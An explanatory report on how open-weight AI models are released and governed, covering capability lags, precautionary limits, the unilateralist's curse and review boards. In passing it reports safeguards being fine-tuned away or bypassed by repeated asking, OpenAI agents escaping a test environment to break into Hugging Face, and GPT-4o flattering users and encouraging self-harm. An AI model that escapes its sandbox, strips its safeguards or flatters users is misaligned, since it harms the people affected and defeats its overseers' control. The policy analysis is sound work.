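# Community-governed release of open-weight AI models, and who decides what a model should not know

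## What is an open-weight release, and what would a precautionary limit on one be?

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model can do. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and alter it. The companies behind most well-known AI services instead keep the weights on their servers, and customers send in requests. Open-weight models are cheap to use and easy to adapt, and businesses and researchers in many countries rely on them. They have also become capable enough, especially at finding and exploiting software flaws, that governments, companies and academics now argue about whether some weights should stay private and whether some subjects should be left out of training. A precautionary limit is a rule that restricts a release before anyone has proved harm and states what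 evidence would lift the restriction. So far, developers have mostly written such rules for themselves. Whether a wider community could write and enforce them depends partly on what publishing the weights does and partly on what precautions are reasonable.

### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of access

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through many multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start as random values. Training adjusts them in small steps until the model's predictions fit a large collection of documents, and further training shapes how it answers questions and carries out tasks. Information about chemistry or Malay grammar is spread across the weights, so there is no separate chemistry file for a developer to delete before publishing.

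Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, is a recent example. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the model in October 2026 through Moonshot's own apps and servers and promised the weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that they were out. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* on Hugging Face (the largest website for downloading models), lists 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights) and the few lines of code that load them. Even at four bits each, the parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes. That would fit on an ordinary hard drive, but running the model at a useful speed takes data-center hardware. Many open models are far smaller. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which collects the research group's measurements, includes an August 2025 finding that models small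 enough for a consumer graphics chip match the performance of the frontier, the most capable systems of the day, within a year or less.

Whoever has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data. Fine-tuning needs much less data and computing power than the original training because it builds on that training. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), for example, describes how AI Singapore worked with Alibaba on a version of Alibaba's open Qwen model for Southeast Asian languages. Someone could use the same procedure to make a model stop refusing harmful requests.

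*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access to an AI system: fully closed; gradual or staged release, in which the developer widens access in steps; hosted access through a website or app; access through a programming interface (API), which lets outside software query the model; downloadable weights; and fully open, with training data, code and documentation as well. The last two are open-weight releases. Many people call all open-weight models "open source", but a company can publish weights while keeping its training data secret, in which case outsiders cannot directly check what the model was trained on.

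Companies have commercial reasons to give weights away. Moonshot had to stop accepting subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other organizations host the model on their own hardware, so it can reach far more users than Moonshot could serve (Krywko 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

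### What a developer gives up

A company that runs a model on its own servers controls all access to it. The company can watch for misuse, block suspicious requests with separate filtering programs, ban customers, repair failed safeguards and, as a last resort, switch the model off. Once it publishes the model's weights, it can no longer do any of this for the published version.

The clearest loss is the developer's ability to recall a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it served from its own computers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million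 downloads a month from Hugging Face when the paper was written. It could take down the page, but people could keep using and sharing the copies they already had.

Developers also cannot monitor a downloaded model, because they never see the requests sent to it. Safeguards outside the model, such as filters on questions and answers, stop working as soon as a user declines to run them. Training the model to refuse harmful requests survives the download, but fine-tuning can reverse it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They argue that someone with enough data and effort can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is tamper resistance, which means making safeguards laborious to remove. Fine-tuning is not always necessary. When British government testers gave hacking tasks to the Chinese model DeepSeek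 V4-Pro, it occasionally refused, and they got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Closed models are not safe either. Users trick them into giving harmful answers too, and their weights can leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days later. The developer's loss of control over an open model also has benefits. A hospital or a bank can run the model without sending its data to anyone, and no supplier can change or retire the model it depends on. Safety researchers also need weights for experiments that an API does not permit.

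### How far open models trail closed ones

The most capable open-weight models of late 2026 are mostly Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. American firms, including Amazon and OpenAI, also publish weights. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (Xinhua, 2026) cites Hugging Face data showing that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the preceding year, more than any other country's. China's industry ministry puts total downloads of the country's open models above 10 billion. Chinese state media, which have an interest in presenting the country's models as successful, reported both figures, but the American complaint that Chinese models dominate the field is consistent with them.

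How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones matters for any limit, because that lag is the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its arrival in a model anyone can download. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the lag for hacking skills. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI matched each new open model with the earlier closed model it equals and counted the months between their releases.

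Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on 70 short tasks that ranged from ones a data analyst could attempt to ones that need deep expertise. AISI also tested the models in a simulated corporate network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a stalled model lacks hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. The open models were cheaper to run. One long run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

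Other estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier differ. Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in hacking skills in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model, but an average gap of only four months in general ability for the first part of the year. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on December 3 and Amazon's open model Ergo 177 days behind.

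The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in October so that 60 percent of it relied on private questions or withheld answers, the gap between the best open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12. The firm also changed the tasks, so secrecy may not explain the whole increase. An undated post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, shows the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models lagging by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. On tests that developers can prepare for, open models probably look closer to the frontier than they are.

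Half a year is a reasonable estimate of how far open models trail the best closed models at hacking. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. It isn't safe to assume the gap will stay the same. Two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems, and a limit on open releases would give them more of it.

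### Precaution, weak and strong

Much dangerous knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes, so developers cannot leave it out of a model without also leaving out useful knowledge. A microbiologist who knows how bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic can choose a drug that will still cure the patient, but the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to cause an infection that doctors could not treat. A model that has learned the subject can help either person, and nobody can say in advance how many of each will download it. Release decisions therefore have to be made under uncertainty, a situation for which environmental policy has a long-established and much-criticized rule, the precautionary principle.

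Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, states a weak form of the precautionary principle. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for putting off cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. Applied to AI, this would mean that a developer could not dismiss a credible warning about a model solely because the model had not hurt anyone yet, though it would not specify how the developer should respond.

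Strong forms of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on those who propose an activity, rather than on the public. A group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners endorsed this position in the Wingspread Statement of 1998. On the strictest reading, an activity is forbidden until its proponents show that it is safe. A developer would then have to keep a model's weights private until it had shown that publishing them would do no serious harm.

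The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle, taken seriously, forbids everything. For example, it forbids approving a new medicine, because the medicine may injure patients, and also forbids withholding it, because patients may die without it. People escape the contradiction only by ignoring some of the risks.

The dispute over open weights closely fits Sunstein's description. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. On this view, withholding such a model also harms people. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI thinks the argument is overstated because attackers adapt faster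 than defenders: a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Hedlin warns that if the United States banned open-weight models, people elsewhere would keep downloading Chinese ones, and America would lose its chance to spread safer designs.

Sunstein's objection defeats the bare rule "avoid risk", but it has less force against a narrower one. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed guarding against the worst outcome only when nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcomes of the other options are unacceptable, and people care relatively little about what they might gain beyond the safe option. The two camps disagree about whether the last condition holds. Someone who thinks a slightly better open model adds little to the world will see little loss in precaution, while a researcher or company with no affordable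 alternative will see a large one.

Delay can also make sense for a developer who isn't especially averse to risk. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed, for the development of wild land, that waiting has a value of its own when an act is irreversible and more information is coming. Suppose that publishing a model brings benefits worth 10 a year for two years and carries a one-in-ten chance of irreversible harm worth 150. Publishing now is worth 20 − 15 = 5 on average, which is better than never publishing. If a year of testing would reveal whether the harm is real, waiting and publishing only if the model proves harmless is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the developer learns nothing from the test, publishing late is worth 10 − 15 = −5 and never publishing is worth 0, so it would have been better to publish at once. Delay is worthwhile when people learn something from it,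 or when defenders use the time to reduce the harm.

### The four parts of a limit

Principle 15 sets the trigger as a threat of serious or irreversible damage but specifies little else. The Wingspread Statement specifies who bears the burden of proof. Sunstein's objection shows why a rule must name a particular course of action, since "take precautions" could mean almost anything. Arrow and Fisher's argument shows why the rule should also set an end to the waiting. Any workable limit on an open-weight release therefore has to specify what triggers it, what happens by default, who must prove what, and what lifts it.

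The trigger might be a score on a test of hacking or biology. If any conceivable danger could set it off, it would apply to every model and lead back to the paralysis Sunstein describes, but a trigger that required an actual disaster would not be precautionary. The default can be less strict than permanent secrecy. A developer can keep the weights private while serving the model through an API, publish a smaller version, or retrain the model without the worrying material. Users lose much more under some of these options than others, and a critic who accepts the trigger may still reject the default.

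Deciding what a developer should have to prove is harder. Nobody can prove that a model will never help anyone do harm, so a limit that required such proof would amount to a ban. A limit could reasonably require narrower evidence, for example that a skilled team with the weights and a fixed budget for fine-tuning failed to push the model past a stated score. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because another team might try harder. AISI says that its tests probably underestimate open models slightly, since it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

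A community could lift a limit after a clean test result, after the systems that the model might attack are repaired, or after the same ability appears elsewhere. Lifting a limit too soon can't be undone for that model, whereas a community that holds a model back too long can release it the next day, having lost the benefits in the meantime.

A policy that DeepSeek published on December 3, 2026 has all four parts. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the trigger for extra scrutiny is a model equaling or surpassing the strongest existing open-weight model in a risk area such as cyberattacks or biology. By default, the weights then stay private until an internal ethics committee approves their release. The company's own evaluators must supply the evidence, and they must test the model without the safeguards that run on DeepSeek's servers, because those safeguards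 are not part of the released weights. For a model that matches the most capable closed models, the limit is lifted only if the tests show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the company's red lines.

### Marginal risk

DeepSeek's trigger rests on marginal risk, a concept used throughout the debate. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible. Developers can estimate it by comparing the expected harm with and without the release. In the example with harm worth 150, if harm worth 140 would happen anyway with models already on the hub, only 10 counts against the release.

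How much danger a release adds depends on what freely available models can already do, and that baseline rises as new models are released. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could take Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A second open model that did the same thing at the same price would add little danger, while one that did it for $10, or attacked flaws that had no fix, would add a good deal. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do.

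### Whose community?

Someone has to choose what triggers a limit, weigh the evidence and decide when to lift the limit. Saying that "the community" should do this leaves it largely unclear who decides, because the term covers groups with different knowledge and stakes. Solaiman separated the AI community from "the broader affected community", and dividing these groups further is useful.

Developers know the most about their models and gain most directly from releasing them. DeepSeek's committee is a community only in a narrow sense, since its members come from the company's own departments and outside experts join by invitation. Researchers can test a developer's claims, but many of them need open weights for their work, so they also have a stake in the outcome. Users range from a display manufacturer that builds its quality control on an open model to a hobbyist with a single graphics card.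 They are by far the largest group in open-model projects, and they mostly notice what they lose when a model is limited.

People exposed to the harm may not belong to any of these groups. Solaiman observes that the people most affected by AI systems rarely work at large technology companies. They are not much more likely to post on a model hub's discussion page. If ransomware shuts down a hospital, for example, the patients may never have heard of the model that helped write the ransomware.

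## Why not let each developer decide alone?

Each developer decides for itself whether to publish a model's weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no common industry standard for these decisions, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The main theoretical argument for deciding together is that separate decisions would lead to problems even if every developer were careful and well-meaning.

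### The most optimistic developer decides for everyone

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when several people can each take a step that affects everybody, and each acts on an honest estimate of whether it would do good. Some overestimate its value and others underestimate it. Since one person is enough, the step goes ahead whenever the most optimistic of them favors it. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

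Suppose that eleven developers each hold a model with the same new ability, and that publishing any of these models has a true value of −1, meaning it would do more harm than good. The developers don't know this value, so each estimates it and publishes if the estimate is positive. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer publishes only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which has a probability of about 16 percent. The probability that none of the eleven publishes is 0.84^11, or about 15 percent, so the probability that at least one does is about 85 percent. In general, with N developers and a negative true value V, the probability that at least one publishes is 1 − F(−V)^N, where F(x) is the probability that an error is below x. This probability approaches 1 as N grows.

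If a majority vote bound all eleven developers, the group would make a mistake only when at least six of them made it at once, which happens less than 1 percent of the time.

Giving every developer a veto creates the opposite problem. Suppose the true value is +1, so that publication would do good. Each developer now has an 84 percent chance of favoring it, but all eleven favor it only 15 percent of the time, so a unanimity rule would block about 85 percent of good releases. A review system that let any single objector stop a model would be as lopsided as having no system. Bostrom and colleagues compare such vetoes to those of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

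The table gives the results for these rules and two others. The last two columns drop the assumption that developers err independently.

| Rule | Harmful release goes ahead | Good release blocked | Harmful release goes ahead, errors half shared | Good release blocked, errors half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone | 85% | under 0.1% | 56% | 0.4% |
| One developer decides for all | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
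| Majority vote | 0.4% | 0.4% | 9% | 9% |
| Unanimity | under 0.1% | 85% | 0.4% | 56% |
| Each decides alone, but publishes only if its estimate exceeds 1 | 22% | under 0.1% | 14% | 8% |

In practice, developers' errors are unlikely to be independent. Developers use many of the same benchmarks and read the same research, so if a standard test misses a dangerous skill, they may all miss it. They also tend to profit from publishing, which could push all their estimates upward. The last two columns assume that half the variance of each developer's error comes from a common source (a correlation of 0.5). Deciding alone then becomes less dangerous, because eleven developers who think alike behave more like one. Voting also protects much less, because the chance that a majority approves a harmful release rises from 0.4 percent to 9 percent. If the errors were identical, the chance of approving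 a harmful release would be 16 percent under every rule except the last. Adding voters does little good if they make the same mistakes, so a hospital's security staff might add more to a vote than a twelfth AI company.

Developers can also reduce the problem without voting. Before publishing, a developer can consider that if it is the only one in favor, it has probably overestimated the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much higher each decision-maker's threshold should be. If the true values of possible releases follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, two developers should each publish only when their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four should each publish only when it exceeds 1. As the table shows, a threshold of 1 would cut harmful releases by eleven independent developers from 85 percent to 22 percent, while good releases would almost always go ahead because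 one publisher is enough. But a single developer that ignores the higher threshold can still publish.

Sharing information would work better than either method. If the eleven developers averaged their independent estimates, they would approve the harmful release only about once in 2,000 cases. But the information can itself be dangerous. A developer may struggle to convince its rivals that a model can break into hospital networks without telling them how.

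### Does the curse apply to AI?

Society often copes with overoptimistic individuals. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should still pass it on for further development, because many later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. The curse matters most where no such protection exists. Armstrong lists rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three. Open weights fit this description better than hosted models do, because their developer cannot recall them if they turn out to be harmful.

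The curse also arises only when several developers can take roughly the same step. When only one company has a model with some new ability, it alone decides whether the ability becomes freely available. That monopoly may last only months, because open models are not far behind closed ones. After that, other developers can make the choice too, and a cautious company's refusal may only delay the release.

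History is a harder problem for the argument, because scientific and political progress has often depended on people who ignored the majority around them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that a vote could also include people who are unable to act themselves. Many members of the public might have voted for Ellsberg's leak. They add that people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among only those who have the means would favor going ahead. A vote restricted to companies that build powerful open models would have the same problem.

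### Competition and caution

*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, a 2022 paper by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, gives two reasons for not leaving each developer to set its own release policy. It discusses releasing foundation models, large general-purpose models that others adapt, to outside researchers. First, a single actor could do significant harm by releasing something powerful and unsafe. Second, because the risks were so unclear, developers would benefit from sharing what they learn instead of each rediscovering the same harms. Cooperation could also counter developers' tendency to take too little care when moving fast gives them an advantage. The paper proposes a review board through which shared norms could develop.

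Developers can underinvest in caution even when they all agree about the risks, so this problem differs from the unilateralist's curse. Suppose two developers know that three more months of testing would be worthwhile. If both test, each gains 3. If neither does, accidents hurt the whole market and each gains only 1. If one publishes early while the other tests, the early publisher takes most of the customers and gains 4, and the other gains nothing. Whatever its rival does, each developer gains more by skipping the tests, so both skip them and end up with 1 instead of 3, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Pooling their risk estimates would not help, since they already agree, but each needs assurance that the other will wait.

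Many people in the industry believe they are in this situation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories ask Washington to support an international effort to build the means of slowing AI development, and cite "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company can slow down alone. The petition is about the pace of development rather than the release of weights, but open-weight developers face similar pressure. A company that spends six months on extra tests may lose users to a rival's model. But companies have an interest in blaming competition for choices they would have made anyway, so the petition is better evidence of what employees believe than of how much caution competition prevents.

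### The July 2026 statement

The best-known recent case against restricting open weights is a statement that technology companies published on July 24, 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces it to the debut of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as leading American models and alarmed Silicon Valley. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By the next day there were 32, including OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Google joined soon afterward. Microsoft's copy of the statement, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by August 3, including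 Amazon and the open research group EleutherAI, but still not Anthropic.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers lose control of what they publish. But they ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and favor "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". Taken literally, that last phrase rules out precautionary limits, which apply before anyone has demonstrated harm. It is less clear whether it rules out limits based on a model's own test results, since the signatories also endorse rigorous evaluation and may think a failed test is enough to demonstrate harm.

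Many of the signatories gain commercially from open weights. As Shepard (2026) observed in *Fortune*, wider use of open models could increase sales of chips from companies like Nvidia. Companies that sell closed models would benefit from restrictions on free competitors. These interests don't make the arguments wrong.

### Who gains from a limit

Critics argue that shared limits would mainly protect large companies. Two days before the statement appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He fears regulatory capture, in which established companies shape safety rules to keep competitors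 out. Even a rule written in good faith can have that effect, because a testing program that costs several million dollars would be a minor expense for Google but could end a university project.

An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives this worry some support. It acknowledges that helping people coordinate can make already powerful groups more powerful. Its example is a criminal cartel that any one boss could break up by leaving, which would benefit everyone else. If AI companies agreed not to publish weights, they would be adopting a safety measure, but they would also be keeping a cheap alternative to their paid services off the market. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether safety or profit was the main motive.

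Limits could also leave customers and researchers dependent on a few suppliers. The statement's signatories warn that a few closed models would become single points of failure, and that outsiders might not notice when those models fail or someone misuses them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research".

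### Would a limit hurt defenders more than attackers?

Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during its security breach in July gave the critics a concrete example. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that staff first tried to analyze records of the attack with closed models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on the company's own machines. They did in hours what usually takes days, and no attack data or credentials left the company. According to Axios, OpenAI later disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, so keeping those agents' weights private had not prevented the attack. Still, closed providers could address part of the problem by giving verified investigators access with fewer filters. The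 incident shows that defenders need capable models they can use without refusals, but not that every new model should be open.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models mathematically who has to wait when a developer keeps its weights private. A well-funded attacker may steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or train a similar model on a closed model's answers, while a small hospital may have none of these options. Commey assumes that each group obtains a substitute at a constant average rate of λ per year, so the probability of still lacking one after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the weights ends any remaining wait immediately.

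In Commey's main example, λ, the yearly rate at which a group gains an ability without publication, is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. Publication raises the chance of having the ability after one year by 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders, so secrecy holds defenders back more. If the rates are instead 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, the result reverses, with gains of 82 points for attackers and 22 for defenders. Opportunistic attackers, who lack the money or skill to find a substitute, gain nearly 100 points in either case. A limit might therefore stop many petty criminals while doing little against a foreign intelligence service.

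Commey then compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions about costs, benefits and rates. Publishing weights with safeguards came out best in 44 percent of them, giving selected defenders access before publication in 31 percent, keeping the model closed in 18 percent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. The inputs are illustrative, so these shares aren't probabilities that each policy is right. The share for closed access, for example, ranged from 8 to 32 percent depending on how widely Commey let the assumptions vary. Commey's model is more useful for identifying what a release review should measure, especially how quickly each group could obtain a substitute.

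*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) is more favorable to early access for defenders. It models a game between a defender and an attacker, in which early access beat immediate public release in 80 to 95 percent of simulations, depending on the model being released. The figure was highest for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had the largest jump in offensive ability. However, these results assume that early access leaves the attacker one generation behind, and attackers who can find a comparable model elsewhere will erode that advantage. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average to deploy protection and attackers take three months to find a substitute. A year of exclusive access then gives the defenders only an 11 percent chance of being ready first.

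### Anthropic's position

Because Anthropic refused to sign, some people accused it of wanting to ban open-weight models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in a post Anthropic published on July 27. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said the company had never advocated banning open-weight models as a category. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

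Amodei objects to releasing dangerous capabilities without adequate checks. He wants any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory testing before release for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks (the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt. This exemption would answer part of the complaint about entrenching large companies, although a startup that built a highly capable model would still have to pay for the tests. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against industrial-scale distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs.

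Amodei also disputes the statement's claim that broad access helps defenders. He worries that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defense would take years. This is a plausible reason to treat biology differently from hacking, where a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within hours. His concern is a prediction about future models, and he says tests should settle the question.

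Anthropic sells access to closed models, so its support for testing deserves the same scrutiny as Nvidia's support for openness. But the proposal also applies to Anthropic's own models, so it is harder to dismiss as an attack on competitors. Amodei acknowledges that effective testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China is also at risk. He does not specify in his post which test result should stop a release, or who should make that judgment.

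## How would a community review releases?

### GPT-2's staged release

The question of who should judge a release, and by what test, first drew wide attention in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. The language model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on about eight million web pages. It wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. The company published a technical paper and a small version with 124 million parameters, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure.

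OpenAI then released the larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between releases, it watched for misuse and gave outside research groups early access under legal agreements. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from several versions. The full model averaged 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million version 6.72, so the last stage seemed to add little credibility. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it could then generate propaganda for four ideologies.

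When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its program for recognizing GPT-2's text was right about 95 percent of the time, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. The company had also concluded that coordination among developers was difficult but possible.

The lack of observed misuse is hard to interpret because GPT-2 may have been harmless from the start, or people may have misused it without OpenAI noticing. Staged release helps most when each version gives evidence about the next, as the credibility ratings did. It helps less with an ability that appears suddenly, because testing a small model that can't plan a cyberattack doesn't show how well a larger one will plan it.

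The delay also depended on people outside OpenAI. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, tried to rebuild the full model and announced that he would publish the result, but changed his mind after talking with people at OpenAI and elsewhere. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, built their own version with about $50,000 worth of computing and published it in August, more than two months before OpenAI's final stage. They reasoned that others could copy GPT-2 as easily as they had, so researchers might as well have a model to study. Nothing terrible followed, but if GPT-2 had been dangerous, persuading Leahy alone would not have kept it from being released, as the unilateralist's curse predicts.

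### The Stanford review board

OpenAI consulted outsiders about GPT-2 but made every decision itself. In 2022, Liang and colleagues at Stanford University proposed a review board that would have made such consultation routine. They divide release decisions into four questions: what to release, to whom, when and how.

Besides the levels of access that Solaiman distinguished, a developer can run an experiment for a researcher, let researchers work with the weights on the developer's computers, or lend them computing power. Liang and colleagues count even a technical paper as a release, because a wealthy group might be able to rebuild the model from a detailed enough paper.

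The developer then chooses whether to release the model to trusted colleagues, people who apply for access, or the general public. It should widen access only under certain conditions, for example after the model has passed a safety test and researchers have had time to analyze it. Decisions about how to release a model mostly concern what happens afterward. Liang and colleagues want researchers to be able to report faults publicly, as programmers report software bugs, and they want developers to tell users when they update or retire a model.

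The board would handle applications from researchers, in five steps:

1. A developer posts a call for proposals, listing the models it can share and the research it considers most urgent.
2. A researcher submits two or three pages on the goals of the work, the kind of access it requires and how to manage the risks.
3. At least three board members, including one from the developer, review the proposal. They judge its scientific merit, its importance and its plan for avoiding harm, and can negotiate a different kind of access with the researcher. The board's chairs then recommend approval, rejection or deferral.
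4. The developer makes the final decision.
5. If it approves, it gives the researcher the agreed access.

The developer can go against the board's recommendation, but the wider community would know. Liang and colleagues hope that the reviewers' discussion would sometimes change a developer's mind before then. They also expect norms to develop from many specific decisions, as case law develops from court rulings. People can agree more easily on whether one laboratory should have one model for one experiment than on whether openness is good.

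Liang and colleagues want a demographically diverse board with members from universities, companies and civil society. They argue that the public would rightly distrust a board dominated by developers, but that a board without any developers might achieve little and lose touch with reality. They leave open whether the board should publish its reviews and the reviewers' names, but recommend transparency unless there is a compelling reason for secrecy.

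The most important limitation is that the board would review researchers' access but not public release, so a developer could publish its weights without asking the board.

### An example with a biology model

Suppose a startup has trained a model with strong biology skills and plans to publish the weights in three months. It posts a call for research proposals on whether the model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. A virologist applies. She wants a copy of the weights so she can try to fine-tune away the model's refusals and then test its knowledge.

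Three board members read her proposal: an employee of the startup, a biosecurity specialist and a hospital epidemiologist. They think the work is important but are worried about putting a copy on a university server, because in 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly. The virologist agrees to work with the weights on the startup's own computers. The board recommends approval on that condition, and the startup accepts.

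So far the design has worked. It got an outside expert to examine the model before publication and prevented a possible leak. Suppose she then removes the refusals with $2,000 worth of fine-tuning, and the model solves laboratory problems that no other open model can. By the standard of marginal risk, this is a serious finding. The startup might cancel the release after reading her results, or it might publish the weights the next morning. The board can't object, because it reviewed a research proposal and nobody asked it to review the release.

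The design would be even less useful against a startup that never posted a call for proposals. A company that suspects its model is dangerous but wants to publish it anyway has an obvious reason not to invite virologists to examine it.

A community could extend the board's role by having developers submit the release itself as a proposal. The four questions would still be useful because they let reviewers recommend more than a yes or no. Reviewers could suggest that the startup publish a version without the biology skills, give the full model only to vaccine laboratories, or wait until a second team has repeated the virologist's test. But they would have to judge marginal risk instead of scientific merit, and they would need test results that at present only the developer may have.

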